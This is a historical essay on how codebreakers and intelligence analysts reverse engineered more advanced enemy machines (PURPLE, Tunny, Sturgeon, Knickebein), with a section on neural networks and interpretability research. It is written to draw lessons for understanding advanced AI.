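# Reverse engineering more advanced technology under time pressure, and what the record suggests for interpreting advanced AI

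## What counts as success, and what it means for a system to be ahead

Reverse engineering means working out a system's design from the finished system or its outputs, without the designer's documents. Intelligence services have often had to do this quickly, on an adversary's machine that contained something they could not build or had never seen. We want to know how far they got, how long it took them, and whether we can learn anything from that history about people trying to understand AI systems more capable than themselves.

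Whether reverse engineering succeeded depends on what one counts as success. In the autumn of 1940, US Army codebreakers built a working equivalent of a Japanese cipher machine that none of them had seen. They had deduced its workings from intercepted messages, according to *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine* by their chief cryptanalyst, Friedman (1940). During the Vietnam War, US forces reduced their losses to the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile while many of its technical details were still unknown to them, according to the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”* (2018), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The codebreakers came to understand a mechanism almost completely, whereas the US forces understood only part of one but had fewer airmen shot down. If both cases are recorded only as "they understood the system",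 readers can't tell what either group achieved or compare it with anything else.

### Exploitation and who did it

Intelligence officers use the word exploitation for the study of an adversary's equipment or signals to learn how they work and how to counter them. The Department of Defense directive *Foreign Materiel Program (FMP)* (2006) covers testing and analysing foreign items and writing up their technical characteristics, and its policy extends to software and documents as well as weapons. An earlier U.S. Army regulation, *Army Foreign Material Exploitation Program* (1987), also explains what the Army wanted from the work, which was intelligence about the weapon, design features to borrow, real enemy equipment to test American weapons against, and a basis for building simulators. Each project plan had to provide for photographs, an initial evaluation, evaluation of the components and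 of the whole system, and laboratory analysis of parts and materials. Nobody could destroy an item in testing unless the plan or the programme's manager allowed it, which is sensible when there may be only one specimen.

The CIA's part in this began on 26 July 1950, when it started its Soviet materials staff, "Sovmat" for short. For nearly fourteen months the staff consisted of a chief and a secretary, according to an internal history, the CIA's *Sovmat Staff*. It asked other parts of the government to collect Soviet products and, having no laboratories, had them analysed by the Bureau of Standards, the Stevens Institute of Technology, and companies such as U.S. Steel and Du Pont. It also had to defend its existence. The Army's representative on the coordinating committee held that the CIA should deal only with consumer goods, and the committee achieved so little that its parent body had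 it abolished in 1951.

Meanwhile, each armed service ran its own programme, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force had the Air Technical Intelligence Center in Dayton, Ohio, later renamed the Foreign Technology Division. The Army spread the work over its technical branches until 1962, when it merged them into the Foreign Science and Technology Center, and the Navy had a centre too. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), founded in 1961, then set up one programme to oversee them all. It listed the exact items wanted in order of priority, sent collection requests to the CIA and military units, and assigned each item to one service for analysis. The work continues today. The DIA's *DIA MSIC Redstone Update 2025* (2025) lists a Material Exploitation Center, with 102,000 square feet of laboratories and high bays, among the construction projects of its missile and space centre.

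The Archive reports that over two years in the mid-1950s, Sovmat acquired 1,815 items and had 922 analysed, a little under half of them in government laboratories, while the services acquired another 2,398. These totals are somewhat too high because they combine figures for calendar 1954 and fiscal 1955, which both include the second half of 1954. The figures come from the CIA's *Sovmat Staff Progress Report* (1955), which lists 516 items analysed in calendar 1954 and 406 in fiscal 1955. Item counts are also a weak measure of what this work produced, since according to the CIA history, one item could be a box of identical pills and another a complete aircraft with thousands of components.

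The people who used the reports complained instead about delays and unneeded detail. On average Sovmat took 180 days from receiving an item to issuing a report, and Guthe (1955), in *Sovmat Program*, found that reports from the armed services arrived one to two years after the item did. Otto Guthe, who ran the CIA office that studied the Soviet economy, also described how his office requested a brief evaluation and received elaborate tests and a long technical description. The work was thorough by a laboratory's standards, but it was slow, expensive and largely irrelevant to an economist who wanted a short judgement.

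The statistics are also limited because most of what American laboratories took apart was fairly ordinary. In 1955 Sovmat's customers were increasingly asking for military aircraft, radar and guided missiles, but the staff had to tell them that Soviet security put these out of reach. The CIA's *Sovmat Staff Progress Report* (1960) lists 423 items and 98 reports for the year, but the staff could still get missiles or the products of nuclear research only by chance. The hard cases make up most of the history worth studying, but they are a small sample, selected in large part by luck. They came from crashes, defections, captures in war, and signals that a system could not avoid sending out.

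### Four levels of result

An effort to understand someone else's system can end in any of four results.

- Describing: the analysts can say what the system consists of and how it is laid out. CIA officers were after this when they secretly examined a Soviet Lunik spacecraft that was touring abroad with an exhibition.
- Predicting: they can say what the system will do in a case they have not yet observed. Friedman's team could work out how the Japanese machine would encipher a letter at a given setting.
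- Countering: they can stop the system from working against them, or blunt it, as US forces did with the SA-2.
- Copying: they can make another one that works. The Soviet Atoll air-to-air missile was a copy of the American AIM-9B Sidewinder.

An item on the list does not always depend on the one before it. US forces countered the SA-2 with a description that had many gaps. Friedman's team could predict the Japanese machine's behavior without being able to describe its casing or the layout of its parts. Their equivalent transformed the letters in the same way, which was all they needed.

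Each level can also be reached for only part of a system, so anyone claiming to have reached one has to specify which part. By April 1939 the codebreakers could decipher six of the twenty-six letters in almost every long message from the Japanese machine. That was a real predictive success, but they still could not read the messages in full. The first complete translations came more than seventeen months later.

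### What the analysts lack

A system that is more advanced than its analysts has something they lack. The gap can take several forms, and each requires different work.

Sometimes a system combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar design. The Japanese cipher machine used rotary switches of the type found in automatic telephone exchanges, which the Americans could order. They had not thought of arranging such switches that way, and had spent months looking for something closer to the rotating wheels of other cipher machines. In other cases, a component itself is unfamiliar. When the National Security Agency (NSA) took apart listening devices that Soviet agents had hidden in the typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow, it found a type of memory circuit that its engineers had never seen (Maneki, 2012, *Learning from the Enemy*).

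The gap is deeper when a system rests on a principle that the analysts have not mastered. American officials worried about this in the 1980s. Their estimate of Soviet military technology, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), put the Soviet Union ahead in chemical warfare agents and some aspects of millimetre-wave radar. The officials acknowledged that Americans had only a limited understanding of some of this work, and warned of weapons that might prove very hard to detect or counter. This warning was a forecast, and no laboratory had such a weapon to examine.

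Finally, the gap may lie in manufacturing. An engineer can know what a part is and how it works and still have no factory able to make it. In the same estimate, the Council's analysts judged that Soviet research organisations had probably become better at developing advanced weapons than Soviet industry was at producing them, citing trouble on the production lines of the T-72 tank and the MiG-31 aircraft. Exploitation teams deliberately looked for evidence of such gaps. According to *Soviet Science*, the Air Force examined the metals, rubber and plastics in equipment captured in Korea and assessed how well each design suited mass production.

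None of these gaps requires the adversary to be ahead in general. In 1983, the National Intelligence Council put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall, and as much as fifteen years behind the United States in some important areas of computing. Yet the Soviet-built typewriter bugs that the NSA found in 1984 used a circuit that was new to the agency. Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director when the search began, said in 1986 that Americans had tended to assume they were ahead in technical matters and that "we have encountered surprise after surprise".

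In many of the famous cases, one device, or one part of it, was beyond what the analysts knew, but they had a scientific and industrial base as good as the builder's or better. They could order switches or call in a specialist from industry. Cases in which the analysts were behind in science and industry generally are a different and harder test, and anyone drawing lessons from the record should keep the two kinds apart.

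### When the clock starts and when it runs out

Analysis time is the time from first access to the target until the analysts reach a stated level of result. Access includes access to outputs, so the first intercepted message counts as first access to a cipher machine. The Japanese machine went into service on 20 February 1939, and the codebreakers handed in their first two translations on 27 September 1940, a little over nineteen months later. Counting from the first intercepted message instead would make little difference, because the Americans had read about the new machine in other Japanese traffic before it went into service and recognised its messages among the first ones sent.

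The measured length of a search usually depends a great deal on whether one counts from the day the adversary deployed the system, the day someone noticed there was something to look for, or the day the analysts got hold of it. The first of the bugged typewriters went to Moscow in October 1976. The NSA learned in August 1983 that an ally had found a bug in its own embassy, began swapping out the equipment in Moscow in the spring of 1984, and found the first typewriter bug on 23 July 1984. The search therefore took nearly eight years from deployment, eleven months from the ally's discovery becoming known to the NSA, or less than three months from when the analysts got the equipment. American diplomats had been typing on the machines the whole time, which shows that physical possession helps little when people don't know they have anything unusual.

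The end of the period must be defined with the same care. The U.S. Army regulation gave a team 60 working days after finishing its work to submit a draft, the programme's manager another 60 to review it, and the team up to 60 more to publish it. A finding could therefore take more than eight months to reach readers. For discoveries that affected current operations, the Army required an immediate "spot report", sent electrically.

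Replacement time is the time until the adversary changes or supersedes the target, so that the finding loses its use. It can differ widely within a single system. Once Friedman's team knew how the Japanese machine worked, that knowledge stayed useful for as long as the Japanese kept using it, but the team still had to recover the plugboard arrangement, which changed every day. Weapons change more slowly. The National Intelligence Council estimated that the Soviet Union fielded new or substantially modernised weapons every five to ten years in each area. The builders of the typewriter bugs moved faster. Maneki counts five generations among the devices that the NSA recovered, all shipped between 1976 and 1984.

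### What a neural network is, and why its makers do not know how it works

The AI systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

The basic element of a neural network is a unit. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and (under one common rule) outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. This output is called the unit's activation. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1, given the inputs 3 and 4, computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and outputs 2. Given 1 and 4, the same unit computes −2 and outputs 0. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Real networks add other operations, but their weights still stay fixed once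 training is over, while their activations are computed anew for each input.

A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, takes in text split into words and pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and runs these lists through many layers. It then outputs a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A large model has many billions of weights.

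Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on an example, measures the error L in its output, and calculates for each weight w whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

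This is why the makers of a network can know exactly how they made it but very little about how it works. They chose how to arrange the layers, they have the training data, and they can print out every weight. But training keeps whatever changes lower the error, without recording why they helped. If the finished model can translate Portuguese or find a mistake in a proof, it does so through some combination of weights that no one designed, and no one wrote down what that combination does.

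Interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Much of it is a search for features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a feature is often spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for weighted combinations of activations, such as one whose value rises whenever the text is in French.

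Finding such a combination does not prove that the network uses it. The number might rise with French text but have no effect on anything that follows. So researchers also suppress the feature, or force it up, and watch the output. If a model that was answering in French switches to English when they suppress the feature, they have good evidence that the model uses it. All of this requires white-box access, the ability to see and alter the inside of the system. Someone with black-box access has only the inputs and outputs, as the codebreakers of 1940 had only messages.

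The four levels of result apply to networks too. A researcher who finds the feature for French has described a small part of the model. Predicting would mean saying in advance how the model will behave on a kind of input that nobody has tried. Copying is trivial for anyone who has the weights, and it teaches them nothing about the mechanism. Countering does not require an explanation either, since developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests without knowing which of the changed weights produce the refusal.

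## Reconstructing cipher machines from their messages alone

Codebreakers working only from intercepted messages have less than black-box access, which would let them choose inputs and see the outputs. They see only the outputs and usually don't know what the inputs were. Even so, American and British analysts worked out the design of several cipher machines this way during the Second World War.

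A cipher machine replaces each letter of a message with another, using a substitution that changes after every letter as wheels or switches inside the machine move. Sender and receiver must start from the same position, so the sender begins the message with an indicator, a group of letters or figures that identifies that position. Analysts have to diagnose the machine, which means working out how it operates. They only have to do this once, but they have to find the settings for each new day or message.

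### PURPLE and the missing repetitions

In 1940, US Army codebreakers solved the Japanese diplomatic cipher machine that the Americans codenamed PURPLE. Before PURPLE, the Japanese Foreign Office had been using an older machine, which Friedman calls the A-machine, and his team already had an equivalent of it. Late in 1938 they saw messages authorising travel for a communications expert named Okamoto, who was to put a new "B" machine into service. They were looking out for it when it went into use on 20 February 1939.

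Some of the first messages on the new machine came from Warsaw, and six of the twenty-six letters appeared in them abnormally often. The A-machine had produced the same effect because it split the alphabet into groups of six and twenty letters and enciphered each group separately. If the six included common letters such as E and A, they stayed conspicuous in the cipher text. The analysts guessed that the new machine, B, was a modification of A, and it did keep the split. It enciphered the six letters with 25 scrambled alphabets, out of the 720 possible orders of six letters, and repeated them in the same sequence. By 10 April, seven weeks after the machine entered service, the team had a correct chart of this cycle.

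Deciphering the "sixes" gave them skeletons of words. In Friedman's example, the sixes for the day are E, Q, A, D, R and H, and the message begins like this:

```
_HE_A_A_E_E___ER__E__REQ_E____HA_
```

Most real messages were much harder to fill in than "The Japanese Government requests that". On 1 May 1939 the Foreign Office began using arbitrary groups of letters for punctuation, numbers and common phrases, so even correctly deciphered text looked like code. The team's translators were also busy with other traffic. Messages in English were easier because, once the analysts had guessed enough words to tell what one was about, they could search government files for the document it quoted. Army intelligence helped them find several. This gave them plain text for parts of about fifteen fairly long messages.

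They now had plain text and cipher text side by side, and expected repetitions that would reveal the machine's cycle, but found fewer than chance would produce. Two identical letters in a row never became the same cipher letter, and neither did two identical letters 26 places apart.

Repeated cipher letters would rarely be missing by chance. If a machine picked a fresh substitution at random for every letter in the group of twenty, two identical neighbours would become the same cipher letter one time in twenty. In a hundred such pairs, the probability that this never happens is (19/20)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The designers had created a pattern while trying to remove one. If no letter ever gets the same replacement twice running, each substitution must be matched to the one before it, and the machine must hold the whole series in some fixed order. Friedman writes that his team suspected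 early on that the missing repetitions would let them break the system, and that they did, although he considered the decisive tables too involved to explain in his report.

To see that order, the team had to compare many messages that started from the same position. They wanted 20 to 25 with the same indicator on the same day. Among more than a thousand messages, they found only about half a dozen such pairs and no larger groups. They could not directly compare messages that shared an indicator on different days, because the Japanese changed the machine's plugboard daily, which relabelled all the letters. The analysts found a laborious way to match a letter on one day with the letter that the machine treated identically on another. It worked in two cases, one of which gave them six messages with indicator 59173 that they could line up. At about two in the afternoon on 20 September 1940,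 tables made from those six messages showed the first repeated sequences. The first two translations followed a week later. This work covered only one of the 120 indicators, but by 14 October the team had solved more than a third of them.

The mechanism they deduced explains why the search had taken so long. It had thirteen rotary telephone switches with 25 positions each. One handled the sixes, and the other twelve worked in three banks. One bank stepped with every letter, one after every 25 letters and one after every 625, so the machine went through 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 combinations before repeating itself. The team had been looking for this cycle within single messages, but the longest message for which they had recovered plain text ran to just over 1,500 letters, about a tenth of the cycle.

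Leo Rosen, one of the team, had already suggested using telephone switches in a device to decipher the sixes. The team now ordered parts for two automatic equivalents of the whole machine and built a hand-operated one while they waited. They also learned that the Japanese A-machine had probably used telephone switches too, whereas their equivalent of it used a revolving commutator, a rotating part that makes one electrical contact after another. Their version had still been good enough to work with for years. In terms of the four levels of result, the analysts could predict the A-machine well but had probably described it wrongly.

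### Two Tunny messages on the same key

In the summer of 1941, British analysts began studying German radio messages between Vienna and Athens. The messages came from a Lorenz SZ40, a cipher attachment for teleprinters that Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, called Tunny. This time the analysts had no predecessor to work from. Tiltman recalls in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that he and his colleagues had no experience of ciphers that worked on teleprinter code.

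In teleprinter code each letter is a row of five symbols, which Bletchley wrote as dots and crosses and which are written here as 0s and 1s. T is 00001 and D is 10010. Tunny produced a long stream of key letters and added one to each letter of the message, symbol by symbol, with the rule that 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. So T + D = 10011, which is B. Adding D again turns B back into T, so the receiver's machine only had to produce the same key.

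This kind of cipher has a well-known weakness. If an operator sends two messages with the same key, analysts say that the messages are in depth. When they add the two cipher texts together, the key cancels out and leaves the sum of the two plain texts:

(message A + key) + (message B + key) = message A + message B

Take the words TANK and SHIP, both sent with the key DWEO.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
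| Message A | T | A | N | K |
| Message B | S | H | I | P |
| Key | D | W | E | O |
| Cipher text A | B | T | F | Q |
| Cipher text B | N | U | U | C |
| Sum of the cipher texts | Y | Q | R | B |

The analyst sees only the cipher texts, from which she works out YQRB. If she guesses that one message says GUNS and adds it to YQRB, she gets KTIM, which is nonsense. If she guesses TANK, she gets SHIP. She can then add TANK to cipher text A to get the key, but she may not know which word belongs to which cipher text, and the wrong pairing gives a false key.

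Bletchley used this property to establish that Tunny was an additive cipher. According to *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), an internal history from the end of the war, the operators sometimes failed to reset the machine between messages. When the analysts added such pairs of messages together, several of the sums began with the same five or six letters, as one would expect if the messages opened with stock phrases. The analysts soon read the opening of one message as "Spruchnummer", German for "message number", but their early attempts gave them only short, disconnected pieces of key.

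On 30 August 1941 an operator in Vienna sent two very long messages with the same indicator, HQIBPEXEZMUG. He had typed the same text twice by hand, with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. If he had typed it identically, the two cipher texts would have been identical, and their sum would have been a useless row of zeros. Instead, one version ran slightly ahead of the other, and the gap grew to more than a hundred letters by the end. Anyone who had read a stretch of the version that was ahead could predict what came next in the other. Tiltman himself recovered 3,976 consecutive letters of key in about ten days. He reached the end of the shorter message, which also settled which plaintext belonged to which cipher text.

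### From a stretch of key to twelve wheels

Even after reading that message, the analysts did not know what sort of machine had produced the key, and by Tiltman's account they made no progress on this for about four months. Michie and Good blame the research section's mistaken assumption that each of the five streams of symbols in the key was a sum of regularly repeating sequences with short periods.

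After about three months the head of the section gave a copy of the key to William Tutte, a young mathematician. Tutte, in *FISH and I*, a lecture from 1998, tells how he went about it. His training course had taught him to write a cipher text out in rows of some trial length and look for repeats from row to row. Take the sequence 11010, repeated again and again, and write it out in rows of six and then in rows of five:

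```
rows of six       rows of five
1 1 0 1 0 1       1 1 0 1 0
1 0 1 0 1 1       1 1 0 1 0
0 1 0 1 1 0       1 1 0 1 0
1 0 1 1 0 1       1 1 0 1 0
```

If the row length equals the period, the rows match. If the rows are one symbol too long, the pattern shifts one place to the left with each row, so the repeats lie along a diagonal.

The first eleven letters of a Tunny indicator seemed to have 25 possible values each and the last letter only 23, so Tutte multiplied the two to get a length to try and wrote the first stream of the key in seven rows of 575. He had little faith in this and mainly wanted to look busy. He found no significant number of vertical repeats but noticed many on a diagonal, so he tried rows of 574, which gave many more vertical repeats. Rows of 41, a factor of 574, gave more still, because a wheel with 41 positions was contributing to the stream.

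The repeats had been hard to see because a second sequence lay on top of the first. In the example, the first sequence is 11010 11010 11010 11010 11010. Adding a second sequence with long runs of the same symbol, say 00000 00111 11111 11100 00000, gives the rows 11010, 11101, 00101, 00110 and 11010. The first and last rows still match, and the third is their opposite. The repeating pattern shows through wherever the second sequence stays constant for a while. If the second sequence had been as unpredictable as coin tosses, Tutte would have seen no pattern.

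The analysts called the regular wheel a chi wheel and the other a psi wheel. After removing the chi pattern from the first stream, they found that neighbouring symbols in the remainder were the same about three-quarters of the time. The remainder was a repeating pattern of 43 symbols, with extra repeats of some symbols. It came from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes stayed still when the machine moved to the next letter, and so gave the same symbol again. The whole section then joined in and split the other four streams in the same way. The chi wheels, with periods of 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23, moved with every letter, while the psi wheels, with periods of 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59, sometimes stayed still. The printed text of Tutte's lecture swaps the two names at one point, but Tiltman's worked example of an encipherment confirms that the chi wheels were the regular ones.

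Michie and Good describe how the analysts also used the indicators to work out what made the psi wheels stop. Each indicator had twelve letters, and ten of them seemed to set the ten known wheels. The other two were too few to set separate controls for the five psi wheels, so all five probably moved and stopped together. The analysts pooled their partial evidence from the five streams and found that it agreed. They traced the stopping pattern to two more wheels, with 37 and 61 positions, which brought the total to all twelve wheels of a machine that none of them had seen.

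Tutte thought the Germans had made two grave errors, the long depth and the poor psi patterns, and that they would have got away with either one alone. Events a few weeks later give his view some support. On 29 March 1942 Bletchley intercepted three messages in depth and soon had about a thousand letters of excellent key. Although the research section now knew the machine's design, it still could not break that key.

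The Germans had meanwhile changed the psi patterns. The psi wheels move on a fraction *a* of steps, and a fraction *b* of neighbouring positions on a psi wheel carry different symbols. The wheel's contribution to the key changes only when the wheel moves and the new symbol differs from the old one, so it changes on a fraction *ab* of all steps. In 1941 *a* was 0.703 and *b* was below one half, which kept *ab* below 0.352 and produced long runs. By March 1942 *b* had risen to about 0.7, which raised *ab* to about one half and eliminated the runs that had exposed the 41-position wheel.

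Another operator error, a pair of messages sent with nearly the same settings, let Bletchley break Tunny again, and in July 1942 Alan Turing devised a way to analyse key from an ordinary depth. But his method relied on knowing that the psi wheels moved together, which the analysts had learned from the weak key of 1941. Michie and Good conclude that Bletchley would probably never have broken Tunny without a stretch of key like that one.

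Luck may have mattered less than it seems, at least in the choice of 575. Tutte said that if he had missed the diagonal, he would presumably have gone on to the other four streams, and 575 would have worked on the fifth because it is a multiple of 23. He said people would then have credited him with pure reasoning instead of "a stroke of undeserved good luck".

### Sturgeon, or understanding without reading

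The German air force and navy used a different teleprinter machine, the Siemens T52, which Bletchley called Sturgeon. According to Weierud, in *Bletchley Park's Sturgeon, the Fish that Laid No Eggs*, Bletchley broke every model it discovered and read a fair number of messages, but it couldn't read them dependably, and those it read were mostly worthless. This later research shows that Tutte was too bleak when he said that his colleagues found out how the machine worked but failed to think of a way to use that knowledge to read messages.

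Sturgeon added a key letter to each message letter, as Tunny did, and then used a second key to shuffle the five symbols of the result. The shuffle made the analysts' methods much less effective. With Tunny, an analyst who knew a message letter and its cipher letter could add them to get the key letter. With Sturgeon, every possible shuffle was consistent with some key letter, so the analyst had about thirty candidates and no way to choose between them.

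Depths also became harder to solve. The shuffle changes the order of the symbols but not how many of them are 1, so when the analyst adds two cipher texts, only the number of 1s in each sum is reliable. In the TANK and SHIP example, the four sums contain three, four, two and three 1s. Five symbols with three 1s can be arranged in ten ways. Counting the arrangements for all four sums, an analyst who correctly guesses TANK is left with 10 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 possible strings of letters for the other word, where Tunny would have left one. Each further message in depth narrows the choice.

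Bletchley first broke into T52 traffic in 1942 because the Germans sent many messages on the same key, a set of which was called a depth. The T52c had a small crank that returned all the wheels to their starting position, and the operators used it freely. The first message Bletchley read was one of forty on the same key. The designers had also tried to strengthen this model by combining its wheels in groups of four. Weierud shows that the change left only 60 possible substitutions, compared with 960 in the simpler T52a/b, and that a letter with an even number of 1s in teleprinter code always became another letter with an even number. With this knowledge, the analysts could read depths of four or five messages fairly easily.

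The T52d was harder to break because its wheels stopped and started irregularly. In July 1943 Bletchley intercepted five messages in depth (enciphered with the same key) on this model, but did not break them until June 1944. The analysts then worked out the whole logic that governed the stopping, which captured machines later confirmed. Bletchley could now describe the T52d and predict its behaviour, but this did almost nothing to help it read new messages. In July 1944 Walter Fried, the US Army's liaison officer at Bletchley, reported that solving current traffic "seems completely hopeless". The Germans had begun to use a setting that made the movement of the wheels depend partly on the message itself, so two messages with the same starting position no longer shared a key. Hundreds of readable messages from another link contained only operators' chat. Bletchley decided the Sturgeon links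 weren't worth the effort, stopped intercepting them and concentrated on Tunny.

Sweden did far better against the earlier models. The mathematician Arne Beurling reconstructed the machine in 1940, as ScienceBlogs' *George Lasry's new attacks on the Geheimschreiber* (2018) recounts. The Germans were sending operational traffic to their forces in Norway over Swedish telegraph lines, and the telephone company L. M. Ericsson built machines to decipher it. In June 1942 the British naval attaché in Stockholm obtained from this source German plans to attack an Arctic convoy. The Swedes faced a weaker model and had steady access to important messages, whereas Bletchley's first radio intercepts had been too poor to read.

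### What the codebreakers needed

In all of these cases the machines' users helped the codebreakers. Tunny and Sturgeon operators reused keys, which their machines made easy. The Japanese clerks made no mistake that blatant, but the Foreign Office announced its new machine in a cipher that the Americans could read, limited itself to 120 starting positions, and enciphered long quotations from documents that were on file in Washington. Accurate intercepts mattered too. The analysis of Tunny would have been hopeless if the radio operators had dropped letters, because every symbol had to be in its proper place in the row.

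Experience with a related machine saved a lot of time. The PURPLE team recognised the sixes at once because the A-machine had them, and Bletchley already knew the T52d's wheel patterns from earlier models. But Tunny shows that a team can manage without such experience if it has enough material and good general techniques. Experience could also mislead, as when the PURPLE team spent months searching for the kind of sequences that rotating wheels produce.

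Operators' errors and analysts' experience would not have been enough if the machines' output had contained no regularities. A physical device has to generate its key from a limited number of parts, and in PURPLE and Tunny the parts moved simply enough that an analyst with the right stretch of text could separate their effects. Whether this was possible depended on the machine's design. The T52d had ten wheels to Tunny's twelve, but each wheel's movement depended on two others. Weierud thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would have broken the T52d if it had been the first model in service and its operators had been properly instructed.

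### SIGABA and Typex

The designers of SIGABA, the main American cipher machine, knew what a codebreaker looks for. In the 1920s William Friedman had broken an American machine invented by Edward Hebern. Its wheels advanced in a regular pattern, so he could solve one wheel at a time, treating the rest of the machine as constant. SIGABA removed that regularity by using five wheels to encipher the message and ten more to control which of the five advanced after each letter. Mucklow (2015), in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, credits the idea to Frank Rowlett, who later helped to direct the work on PURPLE.

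SIGABA's users also gave codebreakers little to work with. Another machine generated the daily settings, so clerks could not choose predictable ones, and the Americans sent much of their routine tactical traffic on simpler equipment. In the last months of the war, they wrongly suspected that the enemy had obtained a SIGABA, and they made a complete new set of wheels for each of more than 10,000 machines.

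German codebreakers began studying five-letter messages from an unknown American machine in March 1944. In September their war diary recorded that they had stopped because the work was "unprofitable at this time". Mucklow infers that these were SIGABA messages, and nothing in the captured records or postwar interrogations suggests that the Germans had worked out even the machine's general layout. Erich Hüttenhain, a leading German cryptanalyst, told his captors that the only American machine he knew of was the simpler Hagelin. But the diary records only about six months of work, at a time when the German army was retreating and the codebreakers had easier ciphers to attack. This is good evidence that SIGABA was too hard to be worth the trouble in 1944, but weaker evidence that nobody could have worked out its design from its messages.

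We can learn less from Typex, the British machine, because the Germans hardly tried to break it and never did. The Air Ministry received the first experimental model in April 1935, according to Erskine's *Development of Typex*. Typex resembled the German Enigma, and in 1940 the Germans captured several machines in France without their wheels. Hüttenhain explained that he and his colleagues had made no great effort because Typex had more wheels than Enigma, which they believed nobody could solve, although the Allies were reading Enigma at the time.

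## Working out radio and missile systems from their signals and fragments

Codebreakers have to reproduce a cipher machine's behaviour exactly before they can read its messages. People defending a city or an aircraft against a guided weapon have an easier task, because they only need to make the guidance fail. They can also use more kinds of evidence, including radio emissions, wreckage, photographs and prisoners' remarks. But they often have to work while the enemy is using the weapon against them.

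### Finding the Knickebein beams

In 1940 the German air force guided bombers to British targets at night with a radio system called Knickebein. A transmitter sent out two narrow, overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other Morse dashes. In the lane where they overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. He heard dots if he drifted to one side and dashes if he drifted to the other. A second transmitter's beam crossed the lane at the point where he should drop his bombs. The historian Alfred Price, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), gives the lane's width as 0.3 degrees, or about half a mile at 100 miles.

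R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, had to deduce the existence of a German radio system for blind bombing from scraps of evidence. He described the work in a 1947 lecture, which the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reprints with notes by T. M. Odarenko, a wartime colleague. Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document that mentioned such a system, and in March prisoners began to mention the name Knickebein. One bomber navigator admitted that it used a beam less than a kilometre wide over the target, according to Today I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams* (2024). On 23 May Jones warned in a report that the Germans might have developed the system.

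The NSA's *Beams from Germany* recounts that on 5 June the RAF intercepted a message from the chief signals officer of Fliegerkorps IV, a German bomber force. The message placed the "Cleves Knickebein" at coordinates that HistoryNet identifies as near Retford, in the English Midlands. Cleves is a German town near the Dutch border, so Jones took the message to mean that a transmitter there was sending a beam over Retford. According to Odarenko, the message also let the British work out the frequency range. Fliegerkorps IV flew Heinkel 111s, and the British already knew what radio equipment those aircraft carried, so the beams had to lie between 28 and 35 megahertz. The Germans were picking up the beams with the receiver that their bombers carried for landing in bad weather.

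A leading authority on radio waves told the government that Jones must be wrong because such short waves would not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. The horizon from an aircraft at 20,000 feet is about 170 miles away. But the waves did bend a little, and German engineers had found that the range was about 30 per cent greater than they expected, up to 250 miles at that height. The first British search flights found nothing, and photographs of Cleves showed no likely aerial. On 21 June Jones explained the evidence to Churchill and his ministers for twenty minutes, and Churchill approved further searches. Officials still wanted to cancel the flights that afternoon, so Jones threatened to tell Churchill who had countermanded the Prime Minister's orders.

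An aircraft found the beams that night, by Jones's account, or the next day, by the NSA's. One pilot picked up a clear signal at 31.5 megahertz, according to *German Bombers Misled by British Homing Device*, a 1971 newspaper report on Papers Past. The discovery confirmed Jones's predictions of the signal's frequency range and location about sixteen days after the intercept.

Jones concluded that a technical expert should be treated as one source among several. He said British experts were repeatedly wrong about German weapons, even though they were often better in their own fields than their German counterparts. He was judging his own rivals, but the estimates for Germany's long-range rocket support his point. British rocket experts estimated that it would weigh 80 tons and carry a ten-ton warhead. Jones's group predicted 12 tons and a one-ton warhead, and he reported that none of its figures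 was more than 10 per cent out.

The British began preparing to jam Knickebein before they had found the beams. They first adapted hospital diathermy sets, which heat the body with radio energy, and then built a jammer called Aspirin that sent extra Morse dashes. A pilot following dashes back to the lane would keep hearing them after he reached it. Jones believed the jamming disrupted the beams and sent many bombs meant for London into open country.

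Price interviewed several of the German airmen and came to a different view. They told him they could usually hear the beams quite easily through the jamming. This is plausible, because Aspirin spread 500 watts in all directions while Knickebein concentrated the same power into narrow beams. But most crews still stopped flying along the beams over Britain, because the jamming showed them that the British knew where the beams were, and they feared night fighters would be waiting there. The RAF had tried stationing fighters along the beams a few times, without success. If Price is right, the countermeasure worked in a way its designers had not intended.

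### X-Gerät and the wrong note

In the autumn of 1940 British intelligence learned, partly from decrypted messages, that the German unit Kampfgruppe 100 was using a more accurate system, X-Gerät. One beam marked the approach to the target, and three others crossed that beam. A clock in the aircraft measured the time between the last two crossings, which gave the bomber's speed over the ground, and then released the bombs automatically. For example, if the last two beams were ten kilometres apart and the release point was five kilometres past the final beam, a bomber that took 100 seconds to fly between the beams would release its bombs 50 seconds later.

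Jones's group soon worked out how X-Gerät operated and which radio frequencies it used, and engineers built a jammer called Bromide. The first few jammers were in service by the middle of November. On the night of 14 November, thirteen bombers from Kampfgruppe 100 led a large raid on Coventry that killed more than 500 people. The bombers flew past a Bromide jammer that had no effect on the way in.

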